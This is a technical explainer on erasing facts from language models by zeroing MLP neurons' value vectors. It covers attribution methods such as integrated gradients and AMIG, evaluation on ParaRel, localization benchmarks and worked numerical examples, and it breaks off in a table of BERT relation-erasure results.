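# Erasing knowledge from language models by zeroing MLP neurons

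## How an MLP layer stores and releases a fact

Knowledge erasure means changing a trained language model so that it can no longer supply a piece of information but otherwise behaves as before. One family of methods works on the MLP layers, which hold most of a model's weights. These methods look for the individual units, or neurons, that seem to produce a given fact, then permanently set those neurons' output weights to zero. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) called these units "knowledge neurons" in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* and used them to update and erase facts in BERT, an early language model from Google.

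Language models learn from text that includes private, copyrighted and dangerous material, and developers may want to erase some of what they learn. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, try to erase privacy-sensitive information. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, also mention copyrighted and harmful material, and the milder case of a chatbot for children that should not discuss guns. A developer could instead filter the output, blocking an offending answer after the model has written it, or steer the model, altering its internal activations each time it runs. Neither method changes the weights, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model without these protections. Gur-Arieh and colleagues count this against steering. An edit to the weights remains in every copy of the edited model and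 adds no computation at run time. However, the operator cannot lift it for a trusted user, and any damage it does to unrelated abilities is also permanent.

### The running state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each token separately. Many papers call the MLP layer a "feed-forward layer" or FFN.

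*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the list of numbers belonging to a token as a "residual stream" that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

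For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is", the score of "Dublin" depends on the final state at the last token, "is". Attention layers must move information about Ireland to that position, and one or more layers must add a vector that raises the score of "Dublin". Methods that zero neurons rely on much of this vector coming from the MLP layers, and from few enough neurons to identify.

### The layer as a sum of vectors

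In its plain form an MLP layer multiplies the state *x* by a first matrix, W₁, which gives one number per neuron. It then applies a nonlinearity to each of these numbers, for instance ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the neurons' activations, *a*. Multiplying them by a second matrix, W₂, gives a vector of the same size as the state, which the layer adds to it. Leaving out constant terms:

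output = W₂*a* = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, a single number, and vᵢ is the *i*-th column of W₂, the neuron's value vector. After training, the value vectors are fixed, and only the activations change from one token to the next. Suppose the state has three numbers and the layer has two neurons, with value vectors (1, 0, −1) and (0, 4, 2). If the activations are 2 and 0.5, the layer adds (2, 0, −2) + (0, 2, 1) = (2, 2, −1) to the state.

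*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) interprets the layer's matrix multiplications as a memory. It calls each neuron's row of the first matrix a key and its vector in the second matrix a value. The key responds to some pattern in the text so far, and the value is what the layer contributes when that pattern appears. On this reading, the layer stores a fact by pairing a pattern with a contribution, and releases it when the neuron's activation is high.

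"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined which text activates individual neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, with 4,096 neurons per layer. It sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in all. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 text beginnings that activated each neuron most, and found at least one pattern for every neuron, 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow. For example, one neuron responded to text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers the patterns had more to do with meaning, and one neuron responded to passages about television shows.

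The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues turned each value vector into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether its top word was the word that came next in the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose to about 3.5% of neurons, which is still small but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In one clear case, a value vector's top word was "part", and "part" came next in 92% of the neuron's 50 strongest examples. But completing a phrase like "in large part" reflects common phrasing more than a fact about the world.

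A layer's output combines the contributions of many neurons. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in a layer, between 10% and 50% of the total, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every single neuron in it. If "Dublin" comes from a sum of hundreds of vectors, there may be no single vector whose removal would erase it.

### Gated layers, and rows against columns

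Current models compute the activations a little differently. In a gated MLP layer each neuron has two input vectors, a gate vector gᵢ and a linear input vector uᵢ, and its activation is a product:

aᵢ = σ(gᵢ · *x*) × (uᵢ · *x*)

The function σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) lists Llama, OLMo, Mistral and Qwen2.5 among the models that use Swish for σ, a combination called SwiGLU, while Gemma uses GELU (GeGLU). Gating in effect replaces the MLP's first matrix with two. The original second matrix keeps its role, and the layer's output is still a sum over value vectors.

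With ReLU, an activation is never negative, so a neuron either adds its value vector or does nothing. In a gated layer, the activation can also be negative. It is strongly negative when the gate product is large and positive and the linear product is large and negative, and, as Gerstner and Schütze point out, the neuron then subtracts its value vector. The same neuron could therefore make "Dublin" more likely in one context and less likely in another.

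Papers also differ in how they orient W₂. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, put the matrix to the left of the activations, so value vectors are columns. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) does the same. Geva and colleagues and Dai and colleagues put it on the right, which makes value vectors rows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also have rows, because they define the matrix with one row per neuron and transpose it before use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the matrix a shape in which value vectors are rows, but indexes them as columns. Zeroing neuron *i*'s value vector can therefore be described as zeroing "row *i*" in one paper and "column *i*" in another. A value vector can be identified by its length, since it has as many entries as the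 running state.

### How big the numbers are

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google DeepMind, has 26 layers, 9,216 neurons per layer and a state of 2,304 numbers, according to Hugging Face's copy of its configuration file (*gemma-2-2b / config.json*). The model therefore has 239,616 neurons, each with a value vector of 2,304 weights. Setting one value vector to zero changes fewer than one in a million of the model's roughly 2.6 billion weights.

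*Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on the model, gives a "feedforward dim" of 18,432, twice the 9,216 in the configuration file, evidently because it counts the gate and input branches separately. The report counts 2.02 billion weights outside the vocabulary tables. Three matrices of 2,304 by 9,216 in each of 26 layers account for about 1.66 billion of these, whereas with 18,432 neurons per layer the MLP weights alone would exceed the total.

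Gemma 2 also normalizes the output of each MLP layer, dividing it by a measure of its overall size, before adding it to the running state. Removing one value vector from the sum therefore slightly rescales the contributions of all the other neurons in the layer.

Gemma 2 2B is a small, old model. Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and, according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), 88 layers of 28,672 neurons, or about 2.5 million neurons in total. Google has since released the models described in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), one of which activates only 3.8 billion of its 26 billion parameters at a time. Researchers, including Avrahamy and colleagues, still work with Gemma 2 2B.

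### Facts, queries and ParaRel

Researchers usually define a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). A cloze query gives the subject and relation in one particular wording and leaves the object blank, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___". Researchers say that a model knows the fact if it fills in the blank correctly.

Most of the work on knowledge neurons takes its facts and queries from ParaRel, a dataset that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 patterns per relation. For the relation between a television series and its first broadcaster, the patterns include "X originally aired on Y" and "X premiered on Y". If X is *Homeland*, a model should fill in Y as "Showtime" in both. The patterns came from earlier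 datasets, Wikipedia searches and the annotators' own knowledge of English, and experts then reviewed them all. Graduate students who judged a sample agreed in 95.5% of cases that the paraphrases were correct.

Elazar and colleagues built the dataset to test whether models give the same answer when a question is reworded, and often they did not. BERT-large gave matching answers to only 61% of pairs of paraphrases, even though the test restricted it to a list of possible objects. It answered 48% of facts correctly in the standard wording, and gave the correct answer in every wording for about 30%. These models are old and newer ones may well do better, but the results raise the question of whether the neurons behind an answer also depend on the wording, which matters to anyone who wants to erase a fact.

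ParaRel is a limited test of erasure. Its facts are encyclopedic (Somalia is in Africa, *Yes Minister* aired on the BBC) and stand in for the addresses and recipes that people do want erased. The original experiments also kept only facts whose object is a single token. Research groups filter the dataset differently. Dai and colleagues kept 34 relations and 27,738 facts, while *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) used 36 relations and 27,610 entries.

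### Four measures of an erasure

The 2024 study also describes the measures that most of this work uses. Three of them come from research on editing facts. The numbers in the right-hand column are invented.

| Measure | Definition for erasure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of erased facts that the model no longer answers in the wording used for the edit | The model still answers 30 of 100 erased facts: 0.70 |
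| Generalization | Share of erased facts that the model no longer answers in other wordings | Asked in a new wording, it still answers 55 of the 100: 0.45 |
| Locality | Share of unrelated questions that the model still answers correctly | It still answers 190 of 200: 0.95 |
| Relative perplexity change | (perplexity after − perplexity before) ÷ perplexity before | Perplexity rises from 10 to 12: 0.20 |

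Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. If perplexity rises after an edit, that suggests the edit damaged more than the targeted fact.

In research on editing, reliability and generalization both measure how often the model gives the desired new answer. For erasure, Chen and colleagues count how often the model still gives the old answer and subtract that share from one, so that a higher score is better on every measure. The score means little unless the model could answer the query before the edit. BERT's answers were erratic across paraphrases, so a careless tester could credit an edit with erasing answers that the model never gave. The 2024 study formally defines locality by whether the edited model gives the same answer as the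 original, right or wrong. This matches the definition in the table only if the test is limited to questions that the original model got right.

The same study also reports the plain average of reliability, generalization and locality, which is easy to misread. An edit that leaves the model producing only gibberish scores 1, 1 and 0, for an average of 0.67, while an edit that does nothing scores 0, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.33. Perplexity should reveal the ruined model, but it measures smaller damage only roughly, because Chen and colleagues compute it each time on just five randomly chosen entries from WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

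## Finding the neurons that express a fact

To erase a fact by zeroing neurons, an editor first has to choose the neurons. Dai and colleagues score each neuron by how much it contributes to the probability of the correct answer. As a baseline, they also tried choosing the most active neurons, which worked badly because those neurons were active on nearly all text, whether or not it concerned the fact. Their average activation was 2.47 on web texts that mention both the subject and the object of a fact, 2.31 on texts collected for the subject alone, and 2.24 on random texts.

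### The attribution score

The procedure starts with several wordings of one fact. Dai and colleagues took theirs from ParaRel and dropped every relation with fewer than four sentence patterns, which left an average of 8.63 patterns per relation. For each wording, they scored the neurons at the position of the blank, where BERT predicts the answer. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so each wording produces 36,864 scores.

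The scores are based on gradients, which measure how quickly the answer's probability changes when a neuron's activation changes slightly. A single gradient can be misleading. If the model already gives "Dublin" a probability close to 1, a slight change to an important neuron hardly affects that probability, though switching the neuron off might change it a lot. Integrated gradients, a technique that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, addresses this problem by adding up the gradients along the path from zero to the neuron's actual activation.

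Let *a* be the neuron's activation on the prompt, and let P(u) be the probability of the correct answer with that activation fixed at u. The score is

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

where P′ is the gradient and α rises from 0 to 1. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum of 20 steps:

score ≈ (a/20) × [P′(a/20) + P′(2a/20) + … + P′(a)]

If the activation is 2 and the 20 gradients average 0.25, the score is 0.5.

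When only one neuron varies, the formula as printed gives the same result as setting the neuron to zero and measuring how much the answer's probability drops. Substituting u = αa turns the formula's integral into the integral of P′(u) from 0 to *a*. This equals P(a) − P(0), the answer's normal probability minus its probability with the neuron at zero. If zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.6 to 0.1, the neuron scores 0.5.

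It also fails in the same way when neurons are redundant. Suppose two neurons both promote "Dublin", and either one is enough to keep its probability at 0.6. Switching off either one alone changes nothing, so both score zero. An editor who relied on these scores would leave both in place, even though switching off both would lower the probability to 0.1.

### One neuron at a time, or a whole layer

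If the score is just a difference between two probabilities, it could be computed without gradients by switching off each neuron in turn. That would take one extra run of the model per neuron, or 36,864 runs per wording. Computing 20 gradients separately for each neuron would take far more computation. Gradients save time only because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron in a layer. To take advantage of this, the program has to scale all the neurons in the layer up from zero together.

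The running time in the paper suggests that Dai and colleagues' program scales all the neurons in a layer together. They report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine wordings. Varying each neuron alone would take about 6.6 million gradient computations, or 500,000 a second. Scaling one layer at a time takes 2,160 (9 wordings × 12 layers × 20 steps). Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, also describe the path as running from a zero vector to the layer's full set of activations. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for tracing a model's computations, gives the number of gradient computations for a similar technique as the number of steps times the number of layers.

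With whole-layer scaling, the scores of all the neurons in a layer instead add up to the fall in probability from switching off the entire layer. In the example of two neurons that can each do the job alone, both begin to matter near the bottom of the path, where neither is strong enough by itself. If their activations *a* and *b* run from 0 to 1, and the probability of "Dublin" is 0.1 + 0.5 × [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)], each neuron scores 0.25. The 20-step sum gives 0.2375 because it samples each interval at its upper end, where the gradient is lower.

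Now suppose instead that the model needs both neurons, so that the probability is 0.1 + 0.5ab. The table compares the two cases.

| | Score of each neuron, varied alone | Score of each neuron, whole layer scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Either neuron is enough | 0 | 0.25 |
| The model needs both | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Whole-layer scaling finds the pair in both cases but does not distinguish between them. The difference matters for editing because the first case requires zeroing both neurons and the second only one. The method can still miss a pair whose neurons are in different layers, because the program scales one layer while the other runs as usual. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, report pairs of this kind in real models, where suppressing either neuron alone has little effect but suppressing both has a large one.

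The method may need fewer than twenty steps. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga) reports that changing an individual neuron's activation changes output probabilities linearly. Where the response stays linear down to zero activation, multiplying a single gradient by the activation gives the same score as the integral.

### Keeping the neurons that different wordings share

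For each wording, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score. Because this cutoff is relative, the top neuron passes whenever its score is positive, even if the model assigns the correct answer almost no probability.

Some of the remaining neurons may respond to grammar or to particular words in the prompt. Dai and colleagues assume that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express it but not the others, so they keep only neurons that pass the cutoff in more than a certain percentage of the wordings, starting at 70%. With nine wordings, a neuron has to pass in at least seven.

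For each relation, Dai and colleagues start at 70% and move up or down five percentage points at a time until facts have between two and five neurons on average. The experimenters therefore largely choose the number of neurons per fact, so that number is weak evidence about how many neurons the model uses.

The filter also cannot remove a neuron that only promotes the answer word, because all the wordings have the same answer. In an extreme example, the sample prompts for "paris" in *knowledge-neurons*, an open-source replication of the method, include "The capital of france is" and "The eiffel tower is situated in", which express different facts. A neuron that passes the filter for both prompts may have more to do with the word "paris" than with capitals.

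### What the method found in BERT

Dai and colleagues found 4.13 neurons per fact on average, most of them in the top layers. For Ireland's capital they found two. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. When the researchers chose neurons by activation instead, tuning the thresholds in the same way, they got a similar number per fact, 3.96. But facts with the same relation shared 2.85 of these neurons, and facts with different relations shared 1.92.

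Setting the activations of a fact's located neurons to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, compared with 1.47% for neurons chosen by activation. Doubling the activations of the located neurons raised the probability by 31.17%, while doubling those of the activation-chosen neurons lowered it by 1.27%. These changes are relative, so a 29% fall would take the probability of "Dublin" from 0.6 to about 0.43, which may well leave it as the model's first choice.

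The comparison also favors the located neurons, because the score used to choose them estimates how much each neuron contributes to the answer's probability. Switching off high-scoring neurons should therefore lower that probability. A more independent test used the web texts, which played no part in choosing the neurons. With the object hidden, the located neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on texts that mention both subject and object, 0.019 on texts collected for the subject alone, and −0.018 on random texts. The two neurons for Ireland's capital were most active on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", and much less active on one calling it an iconic destination.

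The open-source replication produced similar plots for suppression and amplification, except that suppression affected unrelated facts slightly more. Its author suspected that some of the supposedly unrelated prompts expressed the same fact.

### Models that write from left to right

BERT reads the text on both sides of a blank, but most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the text before it. *knowledge-neurons* adapts the method to these models by scoring neurons at the last position of the prompt. If the answer has several tokens, it computes the scores once for each token and averages them. ParaRel is an awkward source of prompts for autoregressive models because its sentences do not always end with the object.

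In 2023, Chen and colleagues made a more thorough change with Architecture-adapted Multilingual Integrated Gradients (AMIG), which later work on erasure adopted. For each word in the query, they make a copy of the query with that word replaced by a neutral token, which is the mask token in BERT-like models and the end-of-text token in autoregressive models. The path then starts at the neuron's activation on the copy, instead of at zero, and ends at its activation on the real query. They add up each neuron's scores over all the words, divide the sum by the layer's total, and keep the neurons above a threshold. As they describe it, the basic method uses a single query and does not filter neurons across wordings.

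If *b* is the activation on the copy and only this neuron varies, the integral equals P(a) − P(b). Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3.2 on "The capital of Ireland is", and 3.0 when a neutral token replaces "Ireland". Suppose also that the probability of "Dublin" is 0.6 when the activation is 3.2, 0.55 when it is 3.0 and 0.1 when it is zero. Dai and colleagues' formula gives this neuron a score of 0.5, while the new one gives it 0.05 for the word "Ireland". The new score favors neurons that respond to the query's words over neurons that are always active, which should help to protect unrelated knowledge. But it no longer predicts the effect of an erasure, because zeroing the neuron's column removes its entire contribution. In this example, the probability would still fall to 0.1.

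Two details of the published formulas could distort the scores. First, the approximate sum multiplies the gradients by the full activation, 3.2 in the example, while the integral uses the difference, 0.2. The score would then be 0.8, which is 16 times too high and more than the entire probability of "Dublin". The same sum appears in *The Knowledge Microscope*. Second, the formulas divide each neuron's score by the layer's total. A neuron that contributes 0.01 in a layer with a total of 0.02 gets 0.5, while one that contributes 0.2 in a layer with a total of 0.8 gets 0.25. A single threshold for all layers would then favor the neuron with the smaller effect.

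To test AMIG on multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, Chen and colleagues suppressed or amplified the neurons it located. For each intervention, they divided the change in probability for the targeted fact by the change for a randomly chosen fact of a different type, then added the two ratios.

| Model and language | Dai and colleagues' method | AMIG |
|---|---|---|
| m-BERT, English | 3.94 | 4.04 |
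| m-GPT, English | 5.21 | 5.60 |
| m-BERT, Chinese | 5.58 | 10.29 |
| m-GPT, Chinese | 5.44 | 7.86 |

AMIG did better in every case, but in English the gains were only 2% and 8%. The absolute scores are not impressive either. Each is the sum of two ratios, so a score of 4 means that changing the neurons affected the targeted fact about twice as much as an unrelated one. The located neurons were mainly in the final layers of m-BERT, but in the early, middle and final layers of m-GPT.

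*Knowledge Localization*, the 2024 study from the same group, used both methods, along with the technique from which AMIG takes its word-by-word starting points. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen and colleagues used AMIG to find neurons in Gemma 2, where a single fact can involve 20 or more. Setting the activations of these neurons to zero cut the answer's probability by roughly 45%, and the top neuron alone cut it by about 20%. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares locating strategies, including DEPN, which uses gradient-based scoring to look for "privacy neurons".

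### Testing the methods against a known location

In all of these experiments, nobody knows where the fact is stored. Chang and colleagues solved this by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training data ended before then. For each sentence, they picked 1% or 0.1% of a model's value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorized the sentence. They then measured recall, the share of the trained neurons that each locating method found.

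All five methods did far better than random guessing. Integrated gradients performed about as well as switching off neurons one by one, and mostly better than picking the most active neurons. The two best methods, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn which neurons to switch off together. Slimming beat integrated gradients by a statistically significant margin in all 24 tests, and Hard Concrete did so in 23. When 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and the method could select 0.5%, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the trained neurons in three of the four models.

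High recall still leaves many false positives. If a method selects five times as many neurons as actually hold the sentence, at least 80% of its selections are wrong, and at 80% recall, 84% are. The task may also be easier than finding facts from ordinary training, which does not confine a sentence to a small set of value vectors. All the methods had higher recall when 0.1% of neurons held the sentence than when 1% did. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be because the information was more concentrated.

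Their second benchmark used passages that models had memorized in ordinary training, including poems, Bible verses and mailing addresses. Nobody knows which neurons store these passages, so Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method selected and measured how much of the passage the model lost. The table gives the change in the percentage of tokens that the model predicted correctly after losing 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest. "Others" means the other memorized passages, which a precise method would not affect.

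| Method | GPT2-XL, target | GPT2-XL, others | Pythia 6.9B, target | Pythia 6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 | −4.8 | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Switching off one by one | −46.1 | −4.8 | not given | not given |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 | −3.4 | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Most active neurons | −29.5 | −4.7 | −26.8 | −8.1 |
| Random neurons | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Integrated gradients did the least damage to other passages of any real method, but it removed less than half of the target. Hard Concrete removed more, but in the larger model it did three times as much damage to other passages. The damage sometimes affected related material. For example, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address also made GPT2-XL forget other addresses.

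Switching off neurons one at a time measures exactly what each neuron does alone. But when Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons this method ranked highest in GPT2-XL together, they did not remove the most. They conclude that a neuron's individual effect does not reliably predict the effect of switching off a group. This blind spot, described above, matters for erasure because erasure nearly always involves a group of neurons.

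The neurons zeroed also far outnumber the four or so that Dai and colleagues reported. In GPT2-XL, 0.5% of every layer comes to about 1,500 neurons in total, and zeroing the ones that integrated gradients chose still left the model with most of its accuracy on a typical passage. Zeroing neurons across many layers erased much more than zeroing the same number in a single layer. A passage is longer than a fact, and Chang and colleagues regard verbatim memory as different from knowledge that a model can express in many ways. Their results therefore do not give a recall figure for facts, but they make it doubtful that finding a few neurons is enough.

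Later experiments suggest that the type of planted text makes a large difference. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on children's stories and repeated some of the material 128 times so that the models would memorize it. The repeated material was 100 ordinary stories in one version and included strings of random tokens in the other. Removing the neurons found by integrated gradients erased the random strings very effectively. It worked much less well on the ordinary stories and did more harm to the model's general ability to predict text. Pruning, the other method they tested, did more general harm than integrated gradients with both kinds of text.

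Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to how models are trained. Natural text has a lot in common with everything else the model learns, so the model can memorize it by reusing mechanisms it already needs. They prove that in a simplified linear network, gradient descent does not converge to a solution that keeps the memorized text separate. Facts are normally expressed in ordinary sentences, so the result for stories is probably the better guide to how well these methods locate facts. Tests with random strings are likely to overstate their accuracy. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, which tested removal methods on planted noise and backdoors, found that most earlier methods had to trade speed against effectiveness.

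Gradient-based methods may also favor later layers over the earlier ones where a model looks up a fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) examined the MLP layers that automated methods select for facts about athletes' sports and other subjects in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Attribution patching, a gradient-based method related to integrated gradients, mostly gave high scores to later layers and missed the earlier layers where, according to the study, the models look up facts about the subject. Causal tracing, which does not use gradients, picked out some of these earlier layers, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, from "query neurons", which activate them. Zeroing only the late neurons may stop the model from stating the answer while leaving the earlier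 lookup intact.

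## What setting a column to zero does

Once an editor has a list of neurons, the edit takes three steps:

1. Load the model's weights.
2. For each neuron *i* on the list, find its layer *l* and set every number in column *i* of that layer's W₂ to zero.
3. Save the weights.

The edit requires no training, and the order of the neurons does not matter. It does not change the first matrix, so a zeroed neuron still computes an activation for every token, but that activation no longer affects the running state. Because the input weights remain, later training could make the column nonzero again.

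### What the layer loses

Setting vᵢ to zero removes one term from the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ that makes up the layer's output:

new output − old output = −aᵢvᵢ

This holds for every token of every input, as long as the layer receives the same state as before. Permanently fixing the neuron's activation at zero would have the same effect.

Zeroing the column removes the neuron's contribution, aᵢvᵢ, on every input. If the neuron for Ireland's capital is also active on a text about cricket, the model loses aᵢvᵢ there too. The damage to unrelated text therefore depends on how long the value vector is and how active the neuron is on that text. The neurons that Dai and colleagues located in BERT look fairly safe to zero by this measure, since their average activation on random texts was close to zero. But they could still be strongly active on a few topics, including ones close to the erased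 fact.

When a neuron's activation is negative, zeroing its column has the opposite effect and adds back what the neuron was subtracting. In a gated layer, where activations can be strongly negative, an edit meant to erase "Dublin" could make that word more likely in some contexts.

The formula also describes only one layer at a time. Zeroing a column in layer 5 changes the input to layer 6, which changes the activations there and in every later layer. The total effect of an edit that covers several layers is therefore not the sum of the terms it removed.

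### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three neurons and a state of two numbers. The neurons' value vectors are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the first coordinate of the output is the score of "Dublin". On the query "The capital of Ireland is", the activations are 3, 0 and 1, so the score is 3×2 + 0×0 + 1×1 = 7. The first neuron contributes 6 of the 7, and an editor sets its column to zero.

| Prompt | Activations | Score of "Dublin" before | Score after |
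|---|---|---|---|
| The query used for the edit | 3, 0, 1 | 7 | 1 |
| A paraphrase of it | 0.2, 0, 4 | 4.4 | 4 |
| "James Joyce was born in" | 1, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |

The edit removes nearly all the support for "Dublin" in the original query. It hardly affects the paraphrase, where most of the support comes from the third neuron, and it removes all of this layer's support for an unrelated fact with the same answer. Suppose the strongest competing word scores 3 on both questions about the capital and 1 on the question about Joyce. The model then no longer outputs "Dublin" for the original wording, still outputs it for the paraphrase, and gets Joyce's birthplace wrong. The edit therefore has perfect reliability but zero generalization and zero locality.

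Zeroing the third column as well would remove the answer from both wordings. But on the paraphrase it would also lower the second coordinate from 4 to 0, removing whatever effect that coordinate has in the model.

The editor might not find the third neuron anyway. With a cutoff of 0.2 times the highest score, it would miss that neuron on the original query, where the third neuron contributes 1 and the first contributes 6. On the paraphrase, it would miss the first neuron, which contributes 0.4 when the highest score is 4. A filter that keeps only neurons shared by 70% of the wordings would reject both.

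### Suppressing or rewriting instead of zeroing

A researcher can also set activations to zero while the model runs, without changing the weights. Dai and colleagues did this when they measured the 29% average fall in the probability of correct answers. Zeroing a neuron's activation at every token of every input produces the same output as zeroing its column. But a researcher can also zero the activation only at the token where the answer appears, or only for certain users, and can stop at any time. A test that zeroes it only at the answer token can miss damage that a permanent edit would cause at other tokens.

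To update a fact, the editor changes the value vector without deleting it. Dai and colleagues subtracted the word embedding of the old answer (the vector that represents the word in the model) and added eight times the embedding of the new one:

new vᵢ = vᵢ − t + 8t′

Suppose the embeddings in the worked example are (1, 0) for "Dublin" and (0, 1) for "Cork". The update changes the first neuron's value vector from (2, 0) to (1, 8). On the original query, where the neuron's activation is 3, the score of "Dublin" falls by 3 and that of "Cork" rises by 24. Zeroing lowered the score of "Dublin" by 6, so the update removes less of the old answer and depends on the new answer outscoring it. On the question about Joyce, where the activation is 1, the update wrongly raises the score of "Cork" by 8.

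Dai and colleagues tried this on ten facts for each relation, replacing each answer with another of the same type, such as one city with another. To protect other facts, they changed only neurons shared by fewer than 10% of the facts with the same relation. The model dropped its old answer in only 48.5% of cases and gave the new one in 34.4%. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, because changing the same number of random neurons made the model drop the old answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the new one.

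Rewriting can also suppress an answer without supplying another. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, compared this with zeroing on 634 passages that the model OLMo-7B could continue almost word for word. Their method changes a neuron's value vector so that the neuron lowers the score of the passage's next word while changing the scores of other words as little as possible. They generated 21 continuations of each passage by several methods, and counted the passage as recoverable if any continuation closely matched the original.

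Hakimi and colleagues changed about five vectors per passage. After they rewrote the vectors, 24.45% of the passages remained recoverable, compared with 71.92% when they set the same vectors to zero. The comparison favors rewriting because they had chosen the vectors to suit it. The difference still makes sense, because zeroing removes only one source of support for a word, and the other neurons and layers may supply enough on their own. A rewritten neuron can cancel some of that remaining support.

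Rewriting also spoiled 19.31% of OLMo-7B's correct predictions of the same words in other contexts. Making 100 such edits to one copy of the model raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.59 to an average of about 69, though the result depended heavily on the order of the edits.

### Models that normalize the output

Gemma 2 normalizes each MLP layer's output before adding it to the running state, so the change to that state is not simply −aᵢvᵢ. According to the technical report, *Gemma 2*, the model uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The following example leaves out the learned factor.

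On the original query, the layer's output before the edit is (7, 1). Its root mean square is √((49 + 1)/2) = 5, so the layer adds (1.4, 0.2) to the state. After the edit, the output is (1, 1) and its root mean square is 1, so the layer adds (1, 1). The score of "Dublin" falls from 1.4 to 1, a much smaller drop than the one from 7 to 1 before normalization. The second coordinate rises from 0.2 to 1, although the edit did not change it directly. On the question about Joyce, the layer adds (1, 1) before the edit and about (0, 1.41) after it.

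The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two coordinates. Suppose the removed term is at right angles to the rest of the output. If it accounts for 1% of the output's squared length, normalization enlarges the rest by about 0.5%. If it accounts for half, the rest grows by 41%. Zeroing a few weak neurons in Gemma 2 therefore does little beyond removing their terms, but zeroing the dominant ones also makes all the other terms noticeably larger. Zeroing the column is still equivalent to fixing the activation at zero, because both remove the same term before the normalization.

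*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) shows in a diagram that BERT adds an MLP layer's output to the running state and then normalizes the sum, whereas GPT-2 normalizes only the layer's input. Editing a BERT layer therefore slightly rescales the whole state, including earlier layers' contributions. In GPT-2, the edit changes the layer's contribution by exactly −aᵢvᵢ.

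### Erasing whole relations from BERT

Dai and colleagues tested permanent zeroing on whole relations rather than single facts. They chose four that often involve personal information: place of birth, citizenship, occupation and place of work. For each relation, they located the neurons for every fact, kept the 20 that appeared most often (about 0.05% of the neurons in BERT-base), and set their value vectors to zero. For place of birth, a successful edit would make the model forget where people in general were born, not just one person's birthplace.

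| Erased relation | Perplexity on that relation, before → after | Change | Perplexity on other relations, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1450 → 2996 | +106.6% | 120.3 → 121.6 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | 143.6 → 149.5 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2279 → 5202 | +128.2% | 120.1 → 125.3 | +4.3% |
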